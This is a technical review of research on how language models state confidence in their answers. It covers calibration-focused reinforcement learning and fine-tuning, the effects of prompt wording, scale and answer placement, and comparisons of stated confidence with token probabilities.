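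RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but only halved it elsewhere. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues object that penalties of this kind reduce accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' own results, which also cover training on mathematics, average accuracy with RLCR ranged from 1.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher than with the correctness reward.

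Damani and colleagues found that prompting a model to reflect on its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than training did. They asked the model trained only on correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

### Why calibration rewards may not be enough

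Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model writes it. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. Wang and colleagues prove two propositions about the consequences of such a distribution.

The first concerns the training signal. Suppose that, after a given answer, the model states the confidence value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward for that value (minus its expected Brier loss) and J the average reward over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. If ηᵢ is the logit, the raw score that determines πᵢ, then

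∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

In words, the training signal for a value is the probability that the model writes it times its reward minus the average reward. A value that the model almost never writes therefore gets almost no signal, even if its reward would be high.

For example, let p = 0.60 and suppose the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.60 in 1%. The expected Brier loss is 0.3625 for 0.95 and 0.24 for 0.60, so 0.60 is better. But its signal is only 0.01 × 0.121, or about 0.0012. If the model wrote each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.031, roughly 25 times as strong.

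The second proposition puts a floor under the Brier loss. For any distance δ, let m be the probability that the stated confidence falls within δ of p. Then

expected Brier loss ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m)

The first term is the loss that remains even when the model states the true probability p. The second is δ² times the probability that the model states a value at least δ away from p. If p = 0.60 and the model states 0.90 or more in 95% of cases, δ is 0.30 and the loss is at least 0.24 + 0.09 × 0.95, or about 0.33. This bound follows from the formula for L(c) at the start of the section, provided that the stated confidence depends on correctness only through the question, the reasoning and the answer.

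Both results are proved, but neither shows that a real model must stay overconfident. The first describes a signal that is weak but present, and it assumes each value has its own adjustable score, whereas the values in a real network share parameters. The floor drops as soon as the distribution moves closer to p.

The claim that concentration holds back calibration in practice is based on experiments. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not improve during the training run. In their benchmark results, however, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82 after RLCR.

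Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. If q is the share of correct replies and z marks whether a particular reply is correct, the new confidence for that reply is

c* = ½q + ½z

If 30 of the 50 replies are correct, q is 0.60, and the target confidence is 0.80 for correct replies and 0.30 for wrong ones, which still averages 0.60 over all 50. The training set has the same number of replies for each target value, which makes low and middling targets common. The model learns confidence from every reply but learns reasoning and answers only from correct ones, so that it does not imitate its own mistakes.

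Starting RLCR from this point instead of from the original Qwen3-8B lowered average ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general reasoning, average ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Accuracy rose by just under two points on both. Four other confidence-training methods also improved on average in ECE and AUROC.

These gains fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism, because CalibSFT both widens the range of probabilities the model states and teaches it which ones to use. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on mathematics and from 0.469 to 0.255 on general reasoning, but AUROC on general reasoning fell from 0.66 to 0.61. On these unfamiliar questions, the model became less overconfident but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

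## Experiments on the scale and wording of the confidence request

Most users of chat models cannot retrain them but can change how a prompt asks for confidence. The example prompt asks for a single answer followed by a confidence score, defines the score as the likelihood that the answer is correct, and sets a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers have varied each of these choices, though often several at once. Kim and Kang point out that a study that changes the prompt usually also changes the answers it scores. A lower ECE can then mean that the model's stated confidence improved or only that the model answered more questions correctly.

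### Several guesses, a second turn and phrases

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested several alternatives against their basic request, which asked for a best guess and its probability. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. One alternative asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people are less overconfident when they consider other answers. Another asked for the probability in a second turn, after the model had answered. A third asked for a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which the researchers converted into a probability using a survey of 123 people. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5.

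| Request | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess with its probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with their probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| One guess with a phrase | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Asking for four guesses lowered ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The results were mixed on TriviaQA, where confidence in a single guess was already fairly well calibrated.

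Much of this gain came from lower confidence numbers overall. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each set of probabilities with one adjustable parameter, which they fitted on a fifth of the graded answers. For Claude 2 on SciQ, rescaling cut the ECE for a single guess from 0.204 to 0.054, close to the 0.048 for four guesses without rescaling. After rescaling, asking for four guesses instead of one improved the Brier score on SciQ for three models and worsened it for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Asking for several guesses is therefore most useful to a developer who has no graded answers for fitting the rescaling parameter.

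On all three datasets, phrases were better calibrated than numbers for GPT-3.5 and worse calibrated for Claude 2, so neither is better in general. Replacing the survey's values with the measured accuracy of each phrase lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.125. That version also needs graded answers, so it isn't a fair comparison with unadjusted numbers.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) extends the idea of several weighted candidates from question answering to judging how likely something is to be true, both before and after new information is given.

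### Overconfidence and repeated samples

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was more pessimistic about stated confidence. It tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most ratings were between 80 and 100, typically in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.63, so its ratings were a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

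Four other prompts reduced the overconfidence somewhat, but none was best everywhere. GPT-3.5 did best when it listed several guesses. GPT-4 gained most consistently from "self-probing", which shows the model its answer in a new chat and asks how likely it is to be correct. (Who appears to have supplied the answer can matter too, as the title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests.)

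Some of the improvement in calibration came from accuracy alone. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100, so its low ECE of 0.064 is just its error rate.

Agreement between repeated samples was much better at picking out wrong answers than a single stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues sampled five step-by-step replies per question from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed as the confidence. Compared with a single stated number, this raised average AUROC over five datasets from 0.56 to 0.73, and AUROC on GSM8K from 0.55 to 0.93. Average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.187. A single call that asked for several guesses had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.65, so it was about as well calibrated as the five samples but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

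The two kinds of confidence can also be combined by weighting each reply by its stated number:

weighted agreement = (sum of confidence in replies that give the answer) / (sum of confidence in all replies)

Suppose three replies give "polonium" with confidences of 90, 80 and 90, and two give "radium" with 60 and 80. Plain agreement is 3/5 = 0.60, and weighted agreement is 260/400 = 0.65.

A third method discards the numbers and uses only the order in which each reply lists its guesses. It looks for probabilities P that best explain these orders, on the assumption that

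Pr(u comes before v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

With GPT-4 on six datasets, this method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. All three methods had an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.68. Xiong and colleagues recommend weighted agreement for ranking because it had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets, but on GSM8K its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance.

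### "Probability", "certainty" or "confidence"

Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence fairly well calibrated, but Xiong and colleagues had not. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, suspected that the prompts explained the disagreement. They tested both teams' prompts, plus new variants, on the same 11 models and 10 datasets. Tian and colleagues' prompt produced better-calibrated confidence scores, especially in larger models.

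One of those two prompts asks for a "best guess" and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. The other asks for an "answer" and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a note that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts in all to find out which parts of the wording and format matter.

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a confidence score helped most. In larger models, the best prompt combined this wording with five solved examples and a reminder to consider sources of uncertainty, such as the difficulty of the task. With this prompt, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 7 points on average. The comparison between the basic prompt and its "probability" version does not fully isolate the effect of the wording, because the scale also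 changed from a percentage to a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

The solved examples had ratings of 47, 89, 77, 24 and 8 to show the model that it could use the whole range. The examples helped larger models but made the ratings of smaller ones less reliable. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, often copied a rating from the examples, so the researchers discarded every reply that repeated one. A zero-shot prompt avoids this copying but gives the model no example of when a rating such as 24 is appropriate.

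How far the numbers move when the answer stays the same is a separate matter. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measure this by comparing ratings across equivalent prompts, using only the replies whose answers have the same meaning:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the ratings

Varying the confidence request across three terms ("probability", "certainty" and "confidence") and three scales gave a robustness of 0.913, compared with 0.986 for rewording the request for the answer. On a 0–100 scale, these correspond to typical variations of about 9 points and 1.4 points. The measure doesn't account for whether answers are correct, so it can't be used to identify the best wording, but it shows that a threshold chosen for one wording may not suit another. A developer who sends every answer below 80 to a human reviewer should choose that threshold again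 after rewording the confidence request.

Smaller changes of wording may matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compares "rate your confidence in the answer" with a request to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both from 0 to 1. On 100 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. These correlations don't show whether one wording shifts the ratings as a whole, because lowering every rating by 0.1 would leave a correlation unchanged.

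### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang kept the wording fixed and changed the numbers at the two ends of the scale. They gave six models questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, without solved examples and with random sampling turned off. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its ratings.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of all ratings | Accuracy at that rating |
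|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported absolute certainty for about two thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those were wrong. In such a distribution, a confidence of 95 from GPT-5.2 is close to a default reply and gives a program little information.

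Random sampling did not remove the preference for round numbers. On MMLU, multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings with sampling off and 88% at a temperature of 1. Training is unlikely to remove the preference quickly either, because a value the model almost never writes gets almost no training signal.

On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models still kept their ratings near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points of the 0–100 scale (12.4% of its range) but only about 3 points of the 60–100 scale (7.2%). Raising the lower end to 20 made no significant difference.

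Irregular scales weakened the preference for multiples of five but didn't remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible values (19%) are multiples of five, but they made up 58–68% of the ratings. Between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the scale. An irregular scale therefore produces invalid replies that the program must handle, without making the model's confidence ratings finer-grained.

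### Whether 0–20 is better than 0–100

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They tested scales with upper ends of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. The 0–20 scale scored highest for every model on their main measure, an efficiency ratio from research on human judgment. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 with 0–20 and 0.92 with 0–100. The average over the seven models was 0.82 with 0–20 and 0.76 with 0–100.

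In human experiments, d′ measures how well a person can tell two things apart, such as a faint tone and silence. Researchers calculate it from the person's answers. Meta-d′ measures, in the same units, how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that information is lost.

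Dai and Wang calculate both parts from the confidence ratings. Let H be the share of correct answers with a confidence above some threshold, and F the share of wrong answers above it. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the normal distribution function, their formulas are

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H₁) − Φ⁻¹(F₁)

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H₂) − Φ⁻¹(F₂)

The subscripts stand for different thresholds: 0.90 or 0.95 for meta-d′, and the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", which the paper does not define further, for d′. The two parts of the ratio are therefore not independent. If the thresholds were equal, the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model, however poor its ratings.

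For example, suppose that 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones have confidence above 0.80, which gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. Suppose also that 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have confidence above 0.90, which gives meta-d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. The ratio of about 0.98 means only that the ratings separate correct from wrong answers about equally well at both thresholds, even though it looks almost perfect.

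A change in d′ alone can change the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which affects the comparison of scales. Dividing the published meta-d′ by the published ratio gives a rough value of d′. For LLaMA-4-Scout, this value falls from 2.00 with the 0–100 scale to 1.87 with 0–20, although accuracy barely changed. Meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, while the ratio rose by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of that model's apparent gain therefore comes from the lower d′. For GPT-5.2, d′ hardly changed, so the gain comes from meta-d′.

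The 0–20 scale also improves ECE, but mostly when the bins have equal width. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE falls by 0.028 with equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 when each bin holds the same number of answers. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the falls are 0.033 and 0.003.

There are more serious problems with the data. Gemini's AUROC, which the paper gives as 0.79, is impossible given the other figures for that model. Let H and F now be the shares of correct and wrong answers that Gemini rated 100. No correct answer can have a higher rating than a wrong answer at 100, and the best it can do is tie, so

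AUROC ≤ (1 − F) + ½ · F · H

Gemini answered 78% of the questions correctly. It rated its confidence at 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. It therefore gave a rating of 100 to about 69% of its correct answers (H) and 65% of its wrong ones (F), so its AUROC can be at most 0.57. The limits calculated separately for the three datasets are 0.58, 0.63 and 0.64. The published AUROCs for Gemini and Qwen3-30B are both above their limits.

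The results are also suspiciously regular. In all six models, accuracy at the most common rating falls by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, a pattern real measurements would almost never produce. And GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K problems, whereas Xiong and colleagues got 93.6% from GPT-4 three years earlier.

The clustering is still credible, because Xiong and colleagues saw it in older models, and Wang and colleagues saw few ratings below 0.5 in newer ones. The exact percentages and the advantage of the 0–20 scale need to be replicated. Switching to 0–20 would do little harm in the example prompt, since each step is worth 0.05 and the 21 values match the multiples of five that models already tend to give. But the published evidence is too weak to justify expecting a benefit.

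### Listing the answer options

Showing the model a list of possible answers changes calibration much more than the choice of confidence scale does, though largely for a different reason. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first without options and then with the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 without options to 0.037 with them.

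Accuracy explains almost all of this. GPT-4o's ECE fell by 0.41 while its accuracy rose by 0.38. If a model is overconfident at every level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence:

| Model | Options listed | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.35 | 0.450 | 0.80 |
| | Yes | 0.73 | 0.037 | 0.77 |
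| GPT-4-turbo | No | 0.20 | 0.612 | 0.82 |
| | Yes | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 0.05 | 0.810 | 0.86 |
| | Yes | 0.44 | 0.361 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o has options, it may not be overconfident at every level, in which case its average confidence is between 0.70 and 0.77. The models stated about 80% confidence whether they were right 5% or 73% of the time. The options made the questions easier, which raised the best model's accuracy to the level of its usual confidence rating. Chhikara's conclusion that options improve "confidence alignment" is correct for ECE, but there is little sign that the models judged their answers any better.

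A developer rarely has a list of answers that is sure to include the right one. Multiple-choice benchmarks can greatly overstate how well calibrated a model is on open questions, such as which element the Curies discovered first.

### Asking about effort or ability

A prompt can also ask for ratings other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including the effort the task required, their ability to do it, and their confidence. The researchers treat the ratings only as possible predictors of errors and take no position on whether a model can sense effort.

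Ratings of effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the AUROC of the best of the seven ratings was higher than that of confidence by about 0.10 in commercial models and 0.08 in open-weight models. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Confidence was one of the seven, so the difference could never be negative. Every model also gave its confidence rating after the other six.

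Testing whether each rating adds information to confidence avoids this problem. In open-weight models, adding the effort rating predicted considerably better than confidence alone. In commercial models, the gains were small on standard tasks and larger on hard ones. Simply averaging all seven ratings made predictions worse, so a developer would need graded answers to learn how to weight each one.

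Effort was usually the best predictor on problems that required several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often better predictors on questions of factual recall. This makes sense, since recalling a wrong fact need not take more effort than recalling a right one. The question about the Curies tests factual recall, so "confidence" is still a sensible field for it. A prompt for mathematics problems might add an "effort" field.

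Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked models to consider one of these aspects before answering hard questions, and allowed them to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was correct on 35.2% of the questions it answered if it had first considered its confidence, and 39.4% if it had considered effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy hardly changed, at 52.4%, 52.8% and 53.0% in the same three conditions. Its advance ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it seldom declined when they were low.

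### Confidence before or after the answer

A rating that comes before the answer measures something different from one that comes after it. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this distinction for reasoning models. In the notation used earlier, with x as the prompt, r as the reasoning, a as the answer and z = 1 for a correct answer, the two targets are

before: Pr(z = 1 | x)

after: Pr(z = 1 | x, r, a)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "polonium", in 70% of its replies and "radium" in the rest. If it rates its confidence before answering, the ideal rating is 0.70 every time. If it rates its confidence after answering, the ideal rating is 1 for "polonium" and 0 for "radium", provided the model has enough information to tell which is right.

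A confidence rating based only on the question can still score well in an evaluation. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used that chance as the confidence in every answer to the question. ECE was close to zero and AUROC was 0.83. Such a rating is useful for identifying hard questions, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

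*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence ratings given before and after the answer in commercial and open-weight models, with 1,800 samples per subject area. Ratings given after the answer were better calibrated and better at predicting errors in nearly all settings, though the improvements were generally modest. The largest improvements were in mathematics, probably because working through a problem reveals difficulties that are not obvious from the question. This supports putting the "confidence" field last, as the example prompt does.

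Asking for confidence could still affect the answer when the confidence field comes last, because the request is already in the prompt when the model starts to write. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a prompt that, to avoid this interference, asks for the rating only after the model has finished its reasoning and answer. This precaution is not evidence that interference occurs.

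None of these studies measures how accuracy changes when a prompt asks for confidence as well as an answer. Tian and colleagues had replies suitable for this comparison, since their second-turn method collected answers before mentioning probability, but their tables report calibration scores, not accuracy. Dai and Wang report that accuracy varied by less than one point across the five scale lengths, but all their prompts asked for a rating. The studies also don't compare a confidence field in JSON with the same request in plain text. Earlier experiments on how JSON affects accuracy don't answer this question, because a format could change the stated confidence without changing the answer.

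A developer can test either effect by running the same questions with both versions of the prompt and counting the questions answered correctly with only one version. If 40 of 500 questions change, with 25 becoming wrong and 15 becoming right, accuracy falls by two percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so 500 questions may be too few to detect a small effect.

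## Experiments that keep the answer fixed and change its source or context

Changing a prompt usually changes the answers as well as the ratings, so some researchers write the answer into the prompt and ask the model only for the rating. If a model then rates "polonium" at 95 in one prompt and at 75 in another, with random sampling off, the difference must come from the text around the answer. Researchers can also keep the surrounding text and replace "polonium" with "radium" to see whether the rating depends on the answer.

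### The same answer from the assistant or from the user

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave four open-weight chat models questions from MMLU with an answer already filled in. In one version, the answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other, a single user message contained the question, the answer and the request for the model's confidence. The researchers measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

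All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. The difference varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 0.35 for Qwen3-30B but less than 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model implicitly trusts an answer because the model appears to have given it. However, the first version asked about "your answer" and the second about "the answer", so the change of turn may not explain the whole difference. The models also had to rate all four options, one at a time, so most of "their" answers were ones they would not have chosen.

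In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect by hiding the model's first answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and could change its choice in a second turn. The conversation either showed the first choice or replaced it with "xx". The researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the two options. When the second turn added no new information, average confidence in the first choice rose by 0.21 if the choice was visible but stayed almost the same if it was hidden.

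Simple copying does not seem to explain this. In a control task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible.

In the example prompt, the "confidence" field comes right after the model's own answer, in the same turn. If these results carry over to JSON replies, that position encourages high ratings.

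### Post-training, the chat template and a possible remedy

Unlike base models, chat models have had post-training and normally receive their input through a chat template. Either difference could affect calibration. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the chat models without the template, on the same plain text as the base models. The table gives the average ECE of the six models. The first column uses the token probabilities of the option letters.

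| Model and input | Option letters | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat model without template | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Chat model with template, answer in assistant's turn | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat model with template, answer in user's turn | – | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Post-training accounts for most of the increase in every column. The template adds a little on average, but not in every model. With percentages, for example, it lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.65 to 0.51. The ECE values are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong, so they are not comparable with ECE for answers a model chooses itself.

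The last row shows the remedy Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose. After the model answers, the developer sends a new user message with the question, the line "Answer: polonium" and a request for confidence in that answer. This requires a second call and resembles the "self-probing" that Xiong and colleagues tested in 2023.

The remedy lowers the ratings, but there is little sign that it helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Exactly a quarter of the rated options are correct, so a model that gave every option the same confidence c would have a Brier score of

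0.25 × 0.75 + (c − 0.25)²

Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 27B from 0.677 to 0.362. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell from 0.927 to 0.612. Giving every answer the same rating, equal to these averages, would produce Brier scores of 0.646 and 0.319. The model's actual scores were 0.646 and 0.301, so nearly all of the improvement could come from an overall drop in ratings. A developer with graded answers can get the same drop by rescaling the original ratings, without a second call to the model.

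The effect also appears with questions that aren't multiple-choice. In the same comparison, the average difference for percentages was 0.10 on GSM8K, 0.08 on TruthfulQA and 0.17 on a version of MMLU without options. For GPT-5.2 on ordinary MMLU questions, the difference was 0.11.

### How much the rating depends on the answer

If a rating describes a particular answer, it should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. For multiple-choice questions, they used the listed options. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible rating after each answer, and compared the results for every pair of answers. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities of rating v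 after two different answers, and M(v) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ_v P(v) · ln(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ_v Q(v) · ln(Q(v)/M(v))

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. The values clustered near 0, and Seo and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they count two distributions as similar whenever the divergence is at most 0.1. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 9, a model writes 9 with probability 0.85 after "polonium" and 0.50 after "radium", and otherwise writes 8. The divergence is only 0.07, although the model clearly rates the two answers differently. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the ratings, so a shift from 9 to 8 counts as much as a shift from 9 to 0.

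Another of their tests is more convincing. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, the models still gave mostly high ratings.

Telling a model to consider its own answer before rating it helped only a little. On TriviaQA, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.214 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.54. Llama improved somewhat more, with ECE falling from 0.169 to 0.121 and AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.60.

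Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Seo and colleagues took 1,000 to 2,000 questions that each model could answer and paired the correct answer with a wrong one. They trained the model to rate the correct answer much higher than the wrong one, with the two ratings adding up to 1. Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.062 and its AUROC rose to 0.77. On MMLU, which was not used in training, ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.056 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.66. Accuracy hardly changed.

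These gains don't establish Seo and colleagues' view that the weak link between answer and rating is a primary cause of overconfidence, because their training also teaches the model which answers are correct. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains ratings directly on correctness, gave Gemma a similar ECE on TriviaQA and a higher AUROC on all three datasets tested.

Xia and colleagues found the same weak link with a different measure. They sampled ten answers per question from 11 models and measured how much more confidence scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, this "sensitivity" was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. For P(True), it was 0.18 and 0.25. A random score of 0 or 1 reached 0.18 in their simulation, so high sensitivity alone does not make a score useful. But P(True)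 also had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on both datasets (0.73 against 0.64 on SciQ, and 0.80 against 0.66 on PopQA).

### Supplied correct and wrong answers

Kim and Kang tested which differences between answers affect a model's confidence rating. They used five open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, for 20 combinations. They started the assistant's reply with "Guess:" and an answer of their choice, so the model wrote only the probability. The answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. If there was no such wrong answer, they used the correct answer to an unrelated question.

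On average, the models' stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for another model's wrong answer. They rated the two equally in 46% of pairs and rated the wrong answer higher in 22%. When the answer they rated belonged to an unrelated question, their average confidence was 0.18. Stated confidence is therefore low for irrelevant answers, but it barely separates a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

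The selection of questions partly explains the small margin. Plausible wrong answers existed only for questions that another model had got wrong, and the rating models themselves answered only 24% of these correctly. A model that cannot answer a question correctly has little basis for rating the correct answer higher. The unrelated answers mostly went with easier questions, which also made them easier to reject.

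In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose suggestibility as a further reason. They hypothesize that a model that is uncertain about a claim may treat the claim's presence in the prompt as a sign that the claim is true.

The form of a correct answer also affected the models' confidence in it. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the reference form 0.114 more confidence than the first form on the list. The reference form was usually closer to what the models would have written. When Kim and Kang supplied the first listed form instead, the correct answer got 0.019 less confidence than the plausible wrong one.

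On questions a model had got wrong, its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer and about the same as in the reference answer. Every supplied answer was in the assistant's turn, so the apparent author was always the same. The model may have been more confident in answers it was already likely to give, which would be a separate effect from the ownership bias.

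These results suggest that a developer who has one model check another's answers can use stated confidence to catch a reply that names a river instead of an element, but is much less likely to catch one that names the wrong element, such as "radium".

### Why comparisons with token probability disagree

Studies differ on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. Tian and colleagues' results favored stated confidence, while Ni and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and Kang, found token probability better for less common questions.

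Kim and Kang show that the result can depend on the text before the answer when researchers calculate its token probability. They collected answers and stated probabilities with the prompt from Tian and colleagues, then kept these and the grades fixed while calculating the answers' token confidence after different texts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 throughout.

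| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's turn | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Question, with "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Request for a short guess only | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Original request for a guess and its probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token confidence in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Moving "Answer:" made little difference. Asking for a short guess made a large difference, probably because a chat model often replies to a plain question with a full sentence. The word "polonium" then has a low probability as the start of the reply, even if the model would almost always name polonium in that sentence. Asking for only a short guess makes full-sentence replies unlikely.

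The effect on calibration was just as large. Let the gap be

gap = ECE of stated confidence − ECE of token confidence

In the first context, the average size of the gap was 0.304. Switching to the last context changed the gap by an average of 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 combinations the other method became the better one. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, had average changes of at least 0.3.

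The context that gives better-calibrated token confidence depends on the model's accuracy. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly, an average token confidence of 0.15 is closer to its accuracy than 0.73 is, but if it answers 80% correctly, 0.73 is closer. Token confidence was better calibrated in the last context in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%. Two teams could therefore use the same method and disagree about which context is better only because one chose harder questions.

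Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published studies that compare the two kinds of confidence, using 15 methods in all. By their reading, nine methods take the token probability or a similar measure from a prompt that does not ask for confidence, and six take it from one that does. They had to infer this for four of the 15 methods because the papers did not include this information. Differences in context are a plausible explanation for the conflicting conclusions, but this remains unproven because Kim and Kang did not rerun the earlier experiments, which also differ in models, questions and measures.

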